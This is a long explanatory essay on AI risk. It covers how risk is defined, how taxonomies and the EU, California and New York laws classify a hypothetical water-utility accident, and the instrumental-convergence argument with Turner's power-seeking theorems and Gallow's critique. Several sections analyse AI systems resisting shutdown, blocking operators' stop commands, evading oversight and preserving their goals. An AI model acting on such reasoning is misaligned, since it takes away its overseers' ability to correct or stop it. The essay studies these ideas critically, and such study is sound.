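# What "AI risk" means: the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe

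## What does "AI risk" mean?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from the development, use or behaviour of artificial intelligence, and the phrase usually refers to catastrophic harm. It covers several worries. AI systems could become better than people at planning, persuading and inventing, and people could lose the ability to overrule them. AI could attack or take over the power grids, water systems, banks and communications that a society depends on. People could use AI to do harm on purpose, or an AI system could behave in ways that look malicious. Complicated systems under poor supervision could fail in ways nobody foresaw.

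A reader can accept one of these worries and reject another, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest. A criminal can use a chatbot to plan an attack without the AI having aims of its own, and a badly supervised system can do great damage without being clever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to a civilisational disaster, argues that misuse, organisational failure, competitive pressure and a gradual loss of human influence need not involve the same mix of capability, autonomy and access to the outside world.

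### Probability and severity

In safety engineering, a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international product-safety standard and applies it to events that AI causes or makes worse. It also borrows an older scheme from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who broke every risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. If someone calls AI dangerous without describing a scenario, nobody can estimate how likely the harm is.

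The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all outcomes.

Suppose one technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 1,000 people every year without fail. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 1,000,000 for the first), so on expected harm alone, a government should pay the same to eliminate either. Many people would hesitate to treat them the same, and they have reasons to. Investigators can study last year's deaths from the second technology, try a remedy and see whether the number falls. The first will probably leave no deaths to study. Its chance of going fifty years without killing anyone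 is 0.999 to the fiftieth power, or about 95%, so fifty safe years would barely help anyone distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from no risk. Even if the yearly risk were 1 in 100, fifty years without a death would still be more likely than not (about 60%). A million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals, governments and supply chains that can absorb a thousand, causing further harm that the expected toll leaves out.

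One reply is that if the million already includes those knock-on deaths and the probability is right, a government that pays more per expected death to prevent the rare disaster will save fewer people on average. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the probability, which is disputed for AI.

The probability also depends on how many interactions one counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so over a year. If one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong and people hold a billion conversations a year, about a hundred will go badly wrong each year, even though any given conversation is extremely unlikely to.

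The probability of a disaster that has never happened has to be a judgement, because there are no past cases to count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this in *Existential Risks* (2002). Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later ruled that out, but Bostrom still classes the test as a risk to humanity at the time, because people can only decide using the knowledge they have. A critic could fairly object that this makes risks easy to assert, since anybody can imagine a disaster and decline to rule it out. Answering that objection requires examining how many steps a scenario needs and what is known about each.

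Touzet and colleagues find that most public estimates of AI risk are incomplete because they measure only what AI models can do. A model's high score on a hacking test shows a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to identify an attacker, a target, a path between them and defences that fail, then estimate the likelihood of each step and the resulting damage.

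### Ordinary, catastrophic and existential harm

Most of the documented harm from AI has been limited to a group of people or a region, though it can ruin lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and gives examples such as self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and lending software, and leaks of private data.

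Authors define catastrophic harm very differently. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but still allows recovery. They give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical comparisons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a much lower threshold of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Although one figure counts people affected and the other counts deaths, the gap is large enough that "catastrophic" means little unless the writer gives a number.

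Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning that it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second possibility includes futures in which people survive. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A global tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be existential even if it killed no one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

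Existential risks are usually treated as a distinct subset of catastrophic risks because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody can learn from an existential mistake. Societies learned to manage epidemics, industrial accidents and car crashes by suffering them and then changing their habits. Some researchers conclude that preventing even unlikely existential disasters deserves priority alongside addressing present harms, while others dispute the balance. Much of that dispute is about whether anyone can know enough about an unprecedented event to prevent it.

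### General-purpose AI, agents and misalignment

Discussions of AI risk mostly concern general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers make these systems. A model is a network of simple processing units, and training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between them when the output is wrong, using enormous amounts of data. Developers do not write out the resulting behaviour, and they have no equivalent of a bridge's blueprint to check it against, so they find out what a model does by testing it.

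An AI agent is a system that makes plans and uses tools to carry them out, with little or no human direction between steps. It may create files, act on websites or hand tasks to other agents. People have less time to step in when an agent makes a mistake, because the mistake may already be an action, while a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only after a person has believed it.

Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, and misalignment is a tendency to use them in conflict with those intentions. Misalignment can arise unintentionally when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at giving right answers. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good examples.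 Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot because it had learned to seek the place instead.

Calling an AI system "misaligned" describes its behaviour and does not imply that it is conscious or hostile. The term also depends on whose intentions count. A system that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everybody else. In a consensus document on research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" for the work of making AI behave as intended, and warn that others define it differently. A system can be misaligned without being "superintelligent", which their glossary defines as able to do any intellectual work far beyond human level.

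### Loss of control

A misaligned system that people can correct or switch off is a nuisance, though perhaps an expensive one. The more serious worry is that people could not correct it or switch it off. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors define loss of control as when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

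In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling monitoring, hiding what they are doing or resisting a shutdown. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer control the outcome.

The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions for the active form:

- Sufficient capability. The system must be able to get around oversight, carry out long plans and frustrate attempts to stop it. Experts do not agree on the exact combination of abilities this would take.
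- A harmful propensity. The system must tend to use those abilities against human control, because it is misaligned or because a person has directed it to.
- An enabling environment. People must have deployed the system where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. What matters is how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

The same model may therefore be harmless as a customer-service chatbot and dangerous with free access to a data centre. The probability that all three conditions hold is the probability of the capability, times the probability of the propensity given the capability, times the probability of the opportunity given both. If each of these were 1 in 10, a value invented for illustration, the product would be 1 in 1,000. But companies have commercial reasons to give their most capable systems the most access, and if that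 raises the last factor to 9 in 10, the product rises to nearly 1 in 100. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them as though they were independent will therefore probably give a figure that is too low.

The conditions also help show where experts disagree. Some who find loss of control implausible argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. That claim is about the setting in which the system works, and it could hold even for very capable AI. Passive loss of control fits the scheme poorly because it requires no harmful propensity and could happen even if every system involved did just what its owner asked.

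### Where the idea comes from

The worry is about as old as the computer. Around 1951, in a lecture in Manchester titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing questioned the common belief that no machine can think for its maker. He expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long, and concluded that at some stage people should expect them to take control.

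In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised a similar worry. Draughts programs of the time could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, but Wiener's argument depends on the speed of machines and does not require them to be more intelligent than people. A machine may act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing. Their ability to stop it then helps little, because they do not know in time that they should. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt with bottles that cannot be sold. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener warned that people who start something they cannot interrupt had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they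 really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design better machines, and Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might end included a badly programmed superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) is a chapter on AI in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. It warns people against assuming too early that they understand AI, a mistake that is easier to make because there is a lack of data for measuring its risks.

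The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people with quite different worries could sign it.

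## How are the risks sorted, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Several groups of researchers have tried to sort these risks into categories, and lawmakers have started to write some of them into law. The lists overlap a good deal, but they serve different purposes, so the same accident can fall under different categories in different lists or be missing from some of them.

The comparison is easier with a hypothetical accident in which a water utility gives an AI agent control over the dose of a treatment chemical. The agent misinterprets a sensor reading and adds far too much, seriously injuring sixty people but killing no one. Nobody intends the harm. The agent stays within its permissions throughout and stops as soon as an operator tells it to.

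### Four classifications

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort by cause, because they want to show where people could intervene. They have four categories:

- Malicious use. People deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm.
- AI race. Competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to AI, even though this is in nobody's interest.
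- Organisational risks. Accidents happen because AI systems, and the organisations that build and run them, are complicated. Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger are the comparisons.
- Rogue AIs. People fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

The water accident fits best under organisational risks. But if the utility skipped some testing because a rival operator was already using agents to cut costs, it was also under the kind of pressure Hendrycks and his co-authors describe as a race. Several causes can contribute to one event, so a count of accidents by category would depend on how far back the investigators looked.

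The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks by how a general-purpose AI system comes to do harm. "Malicious use" covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. "Malfunctions" include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. "Systemic risks" are the effects of wide adoption on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The water accident is a malfunction caused by ordinary unreliability. An AI system escaping human control is also a malfunction, although an engineer would probably prevent the two in quite different ways.

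The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a catalogue of what other people have written. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier documents and sorted them twice. One sorting is by cause, and records whether a human or an AI system acted, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other is by subject, with seven domains:

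- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The water accident is classified as an unintentional act by an AI system after deployment. Its domain is AI system safety, under a subheading for systems that lack capability or robustness. This classification depends on the source's account, because the researchers coded each risk as its source presented it. If a source had attributed the same injuries to the utility's managers trusting the agent too much, the researchers would have coded the cause as human and the subject as overreliance.

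In the 2024 version, AI systems caused 51% of the risks and humans caused 34%. About as many risks were intentional (35%) as unintentional (37%). These percentages measure how often authors described a kind of risk, not how likely it is. Competition between developers accounts for about 1% of the entries, yet Hendrycks and his co-authors make it one of their four categories. On average, the documents covered 7 of the repository's 23 subdomains, and none covered more than 16.

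The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a more practical purpose. It is a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports, the Code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
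- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code also describes traits that help identify systemic risks, such as harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harm or is hard to reverse.

None of the four categories fits the water accident well. The chemical category is aimed mainly at people who want to make or release weapons. Loss of control seems to fit better, because the Code defines it as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). An agent that overdoses a town's water was arguably not being reliably directed, but on that reading nearly every serious error by an AI agent would be a loss of control. The operator in this case also shut the agent down at the first attempt.

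The word "systemic" has different meanings in these lists. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI on society as a whole, and they put cyberattacks and loss of control elsewhere. In the EU's Code, cyberattacks and loss of control are systemic risks, while unemployment is not one of the four.

*Dimensional Characterization* describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. These include whether harm is intentional, whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, and whether one system or several are involved. This is more informative, since the water accident can be classed as unintentional, a failure and the work of a single agent all at once. But the paper oddly classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", which it defines as mostly confined to those directly involved, even though such weapons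 are built to kill bystanders.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by probability and severity, but it defines systemic risk more narrowly. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of real or foreseeable harm to things such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and people who use products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

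An overdose at a single plant would probably not qualify. It might if the fault lay in a general-purpose model that hundreds of utilities had installed, since the same mistake could then happen at all of them. Other terms in the Act fit the accident better. An AI system whose failure could endanger people through their water supply is likely to be "high-risk", a category with its own duties on testing and human oversight. Serious harm to even one person's health is a "serious incident".

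The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. It kept the Act's basic approach and mainly changed deadlines and supervision, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A European utility could therefore have this accident in December 2026, almost a year before those duties begin.

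California chose a number. Its law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ basic calculations to train. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

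- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The water accident passes the numerical test, because 60 is more than 50, but fails the test of conduct. The agent did not help make a weapon, and it did not evade anyone's control. A human operator who misread a gauge and poisoned 60 people might face lawsuits or a negligence charge, but would be unlikely to be charged with murder or assault, which generally require some form of intent. The law has no test for what an AI agent intends. Even if the injuries were the same, the law would not apply at all if the utility's agent ran on a model below the computing threshold.

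The developer might still have to report the accident. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law does not define loss of control, so the developer would have to decide whether a misread sensor counts as loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same words as California's law. The New York State Senate bill (2026) that rewrote the act has the same threshold and the same three kinds of conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the new one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two. The original applied to harm to 100 or more people, so the 60 injuries would have been too few. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an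 earlier draft of California's SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 deaths, which would have excluded the water accident because nobody dies in it.

Lawmakers evidently arrived at 50 by negotiation, and the figure is tiny beside the ones researchers use. Grey and Segerie's threshold is about 800 million people affected, whereas a bad coach crash could injure more than 50. The low figure is easier to understand because it helps define which risks developers must report on, and a company would want to know about a problem long before it affected millions of people. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. Neither law forbids them to release a dangerous model. New York's original version prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and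 required an independent audit every year, but Cooley notes that both provisions were removed when the bill was rewritten.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026 and that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced the enforcement unit on 17 November. The White House urged Congress in March to override state AI laws, so the definitions may not last.

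### How small changes move the accident

The table changes one fact at a time. In every row the agent runs on a frontier model and 60 people suffer serious injuries.

| What happens | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a sensor | Organisational risk | Malfunction (reliability) | None of the four | Enough injuries, but none of the listed conduct |
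| The agent also blocks the operator's command to stop | Rogue AI | Malfunction (loss of control) | Loss of control | Catastrophic, because the agent evaded control |
| A criminal uses an AI agent to break into the plant and raise the dose | Malicious use | Malicious use (cyberattack) | Cyber offence | Catastrophic if the agent attacked without meaningful human oversight |
| The agent injures one person in each of 60 towns, on different days | Organisational risk | Malfunction (reliability) | None of the four | No single incident is large enough |

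The American laws' clause on cyberattacks covers only an AI system that acts without meaningful human oversight. Oddly, a criminal who supervised every step could therefore injure the same 60 people without meeting that clause. A prosecutor might still argue that poisoning a water supply amounts to releasing a chemical weapon, which the laws list separately and cover with or without supervision. California's legislators were presumably content to leave closely supervised crimes to ordinary criminal law.

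The American and European definitions would treat one injury in each of 60 towns differently. California and New York count only the victims of a single incident, so harm spread across many small incidents never reaches the threshold, however large the total. The EU's definition of systemic risk requires that harm can spread, so the 60 injuries look more systemic because they happen in 60 places. A slow accumulation of damage, which Barrett and colleagues distinguish from a sudden "decisive" loss of control, would also be hard to fit into the American definitions.

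I would not conclude from this that one of the definitions is wrong.

A state that wants a report within days needs a test that a company can apply that quickly, such as the number of people hurt in one incident. But this test leaves out harm spread across many small incidents.

### Causes that are neither misuse nor accident

Most of these lists at some point separate misuse, where somebody means to do harm, from accidents. In a 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised this division for directing attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. The chain of causes is often much longer, and people could have broken it earlier.

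At the water utility, the last step before the accident was a misread sensor. An investigator who looked further back might find that the utility had cut its night staff because of a shrinking budget, that the supplier had rushed the product out ahead of a competitor, and that no regulator had the job of checking it. Each decision may have been sensible for the people who made it. A better sensor or a better agent would not remove these pressures, so the next accident would probably just have a different last step.

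Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective, and they also applied it to how AI changes people's circumstances. Suppose AI made it much easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that relied on its submarines to deter an attack might fear losing them and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Nuclear war would have become more likely, even though the AI worked properly and nobody misused it in the usual sense.

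A category for structural causes could include all the others, because every harm has a background of budgets, rivalries and weak rules. It can also excuse people too easily, since a manager who ignored a warning can blame the market. Structural causes work better as an additional question to investigate than as a separate category. An investigator can hold the manager responsible and still ask why so many managers in the same position ignore the same warning.

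### The lists of AI ethics and AI safety

Lists also leave out different risks depending on who wrote them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and Bengio and colleagues point to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, that deal with the broader concerns. Most of the dropped subjects belong to AI ethics, a research field that developed largely separately from AI safety.

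*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with harm from systems already in use, such as racial disparities, facial recognition and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models and systems that improve themselves appeared almost only in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

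The two researchers then had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, they classed 72 as mentioning both sets of concerns without connecting them, 59 as trying to join them, and 32 as attacking the other side. Attacks were more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Some of the ethics papers argued that people who fear loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, or that talk of future extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

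It is easy to read too much into the 95.4% figure. A paper about making an image classifier more robust has no particular reason to discuss racial justice, and leaving it out is hardly evidence of hostility. The scoring was also somewhat subjective. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, their agreement with the language model was modest at first (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so part of the improvement may have come from the researchers deferring to the model.

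Even so, the gap matters in practice. After the water accident, a safety researcher would probably want to know why the agent failed on an unusual reading and whether other agents would do the same. An ethics researcher would more likely ask which neighbourhoods drank the water, whether the residents had any say in using an agent, and whom they can hold to account. The utility needs answers to all these questions, but few papers in either collection would help it with both the safety and the ethics questions.

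## Why might AI that outthinks people be dangerous?

The fear of losing control of highly capable AI rests mainly on an argument about goals. If a system were much better than people at getting what it aimed for, and it aimed for the wrong thing, people might be unable to stop it. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can become better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
2. Intelligence does not commit a system to any particular goals.
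3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Training may not instil the goals that developers intended.
5. A system that is far enough ahead of people could pursue its goals against their opposition.

If all five are true, an AI system could disempower people without hating them. A "goal" here means whatever outcome a system reliably steers towards, such as checkmate for a chess program.

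The conclusion is only that this could happen. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom went further and suggested that an existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. That stronger conclusion requires replacing every "can" and "may" in the list with something like "probably will". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never wrote out the full argument.

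### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to make paperclips or, in one of Gallow's examples, to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is right, a machine won't necessarily acquire human decency as it becomes more intelligent.

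An AI could reason well about ethics without being motivated to act ethically, just as a swindler may understand exactly why his victims deserve honesty and use that understanding to choose more convincing lies. Some people nevertheless expect greater intelligence to bring better morals. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) mentions the possibility that more intelligent systems would also reason better about ethics, which might make them safer if they had suitable moral motivation.

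The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A child can grow up to speak any language, but one raised in Lisbon will very probably speak Portuguese. Similarly, a system that developers train to do a task may be far more likely to have the goal of doing that task than any strange alternative.

### Why most goals favour staying on

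In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their final goals were. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence" and listed things that would help with most goals, including survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A system that aims to calculate as many digits of π as possible can calculate more with more computers, and none once it is switched off. People might interfere with the calculation, and they use energy and materials that could go into computers.

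A small example shows why an AI's final goal may not matter much. Suppose an AI agent is told to shut down. If it obeys, the only possible outcome is being off. If it ignores the command, it can choose any one of three others: proving theorems, running a factory or tending a garden. Suppose also that the value the agent places on each outcome is drawn independently at random from the same range, and that it chooses the outcome it values most. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the agent ignores the command three times in four. It does this because it has more options when it stays on, not because it has a survival instinct. If staying on offered 999 outcomes, the agent would obey only one time in a thousand.

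Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them each time the agent acts. A "reward function" gives every state a value, and an "optimal policy" is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

The proof works by shuffling rewards. In the example, four different values, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on an outcome that requires staying on. The count is the same for any four different values, so it doesn't matter whether high values are common or rare. In the general theorem, the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. For any reward function, at least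 as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown, and when the agent has several other places to settle, far more of them can favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has only one possible outcome, worth 0.5 on average. An agent that is on can choose the best of several outcomes, which is worth about 0.67 on average if there are two and 0.75 if there are three. By this definition, an agent that stays on is seeking power, even if it only does something harmless like gardening.

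They also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, although hardly any resemble the game's real scoring system.

The result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with the single state that came right after refusing, and each would be better half the time. The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, which is the part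 people worry about.

### Does a random goal lead to catastrophe?

Gallow grants that a superintelligence would have random goals but still finds the case for catastrophe weak. One reason is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people do what they want, but few try to get it, because trying takes years and usually fails. Similarly, a robot that aims only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time if it took over the world first.

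Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, random goals are equally likely to favour either. When choices come in sequence, an agent with random goals tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later, which is the bias in the shutdown example. But an act that keeps more choices open can also risk destroying the agent. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same decision again each time it survives. Most of its possible plans involve pulling the trigger at least once. An agent that picks its favourite plan according to random goals will therefore probably play, with a one-in-six risk of destruction each time.

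Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list, an agent's tendency to keep its goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its present goals and then choose between A and B, or adopt new goals that will make it choose A. There are three possible outcomes: keeping its goals and getting A, keeping its goals and getting B, and changing its goals and getting A. If the values of all three are drawn at random from the same range, changing goals is best only one time in three. This matters for safety because an agent that protects its goals may resist developers who want to correct them. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

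Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent. Even where there is a bias, it may be small. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion, for example, is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "random" means. Gallow allows an agent to care about every detail of how it reaches an outcome, so calculating π beside living people and calculating π after killing them count as different outcomes with unrelated values. Such an agent might well dislike the second for no reason at all. Real goals are probably more orderly. A system that aims for digits of π would presumably prefer any future with more digits to any future with fewer, and be indifferent to everything else. Extra computers would help such a system in nearly every situation, so Bostrom's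 argument regains much of its strength.

In an online discussion of the draft, Gallow replied that taking goals to be random was the most natural reading of the thesis and a charitable one, and reasonably asked critics which distribution of goals they would use instead. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a similar demand about another part of the argument. Bostrom's reasoning depends on some acts "promoting" a goal, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the frightening conclusions.

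### Trained goals are not random

Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Gallow calls this a fair concern about Bostrom's argument but sets it aside to study the random case. Turner and his colleagues raise the same concern about their own theorem, since developers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the shutdown example, a sensible developer would aim for one of the six arrangements that put the highest value on obeying the command.

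Suppose training achieves this nine times in ten and leaves the agent with a random goal the tenth time. The agent would then ignore the command in 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%, of cases. The figures are invented, but they show how far the three-in-four result can fall when training usually works. Even a small failure rate could still be alarming in a system that millions of people use.

Training can also make an AI system more likely to avoid shutdown than a random goal would. Suppose a company rewards an agent for keeping a website online. The agent cannot restart the server after being shut down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown that a random goal might not give it. Many jobs that companies most want AI to do are long and open-ended, and a system that learned to care about finishing them would tend to prefer staying on. Whether training helps therefore depends on whether it teaches the system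 to accept interruption as well as to do the job.

Several researchers have tried to extend the mathematics from ideal agents to trained ones. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, summarises two further results. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect from one goal to another, including many that are not optimal, tend to seek power. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied agents that learn a goal from training. As with the agent that ignored the coin once it had moved, good behaviour in training may not show which goal a system has learned. If shutdown never came up in training, the training doesn't settle how the agent values it, and the agent is likely to avoid it.

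This brings back some of the randomness that training was supposed to remove, but not all of it, because developers can include shutdown commands in training, and a system may generalise from the examples as they hoped. The theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals, so researchers have to examine a particular system to find out what goal it has learned.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, humanity will go extinct, and they call for an international halt to its development.

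Their case relies mainly on the claim that training produces goals nobody chose, and less on the idea that an AI's goals would be random. They expect a superintelligence to have preferences loosely related to its training, and to satisfy them in ways that leave no place for people. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted artificial sweeteners.

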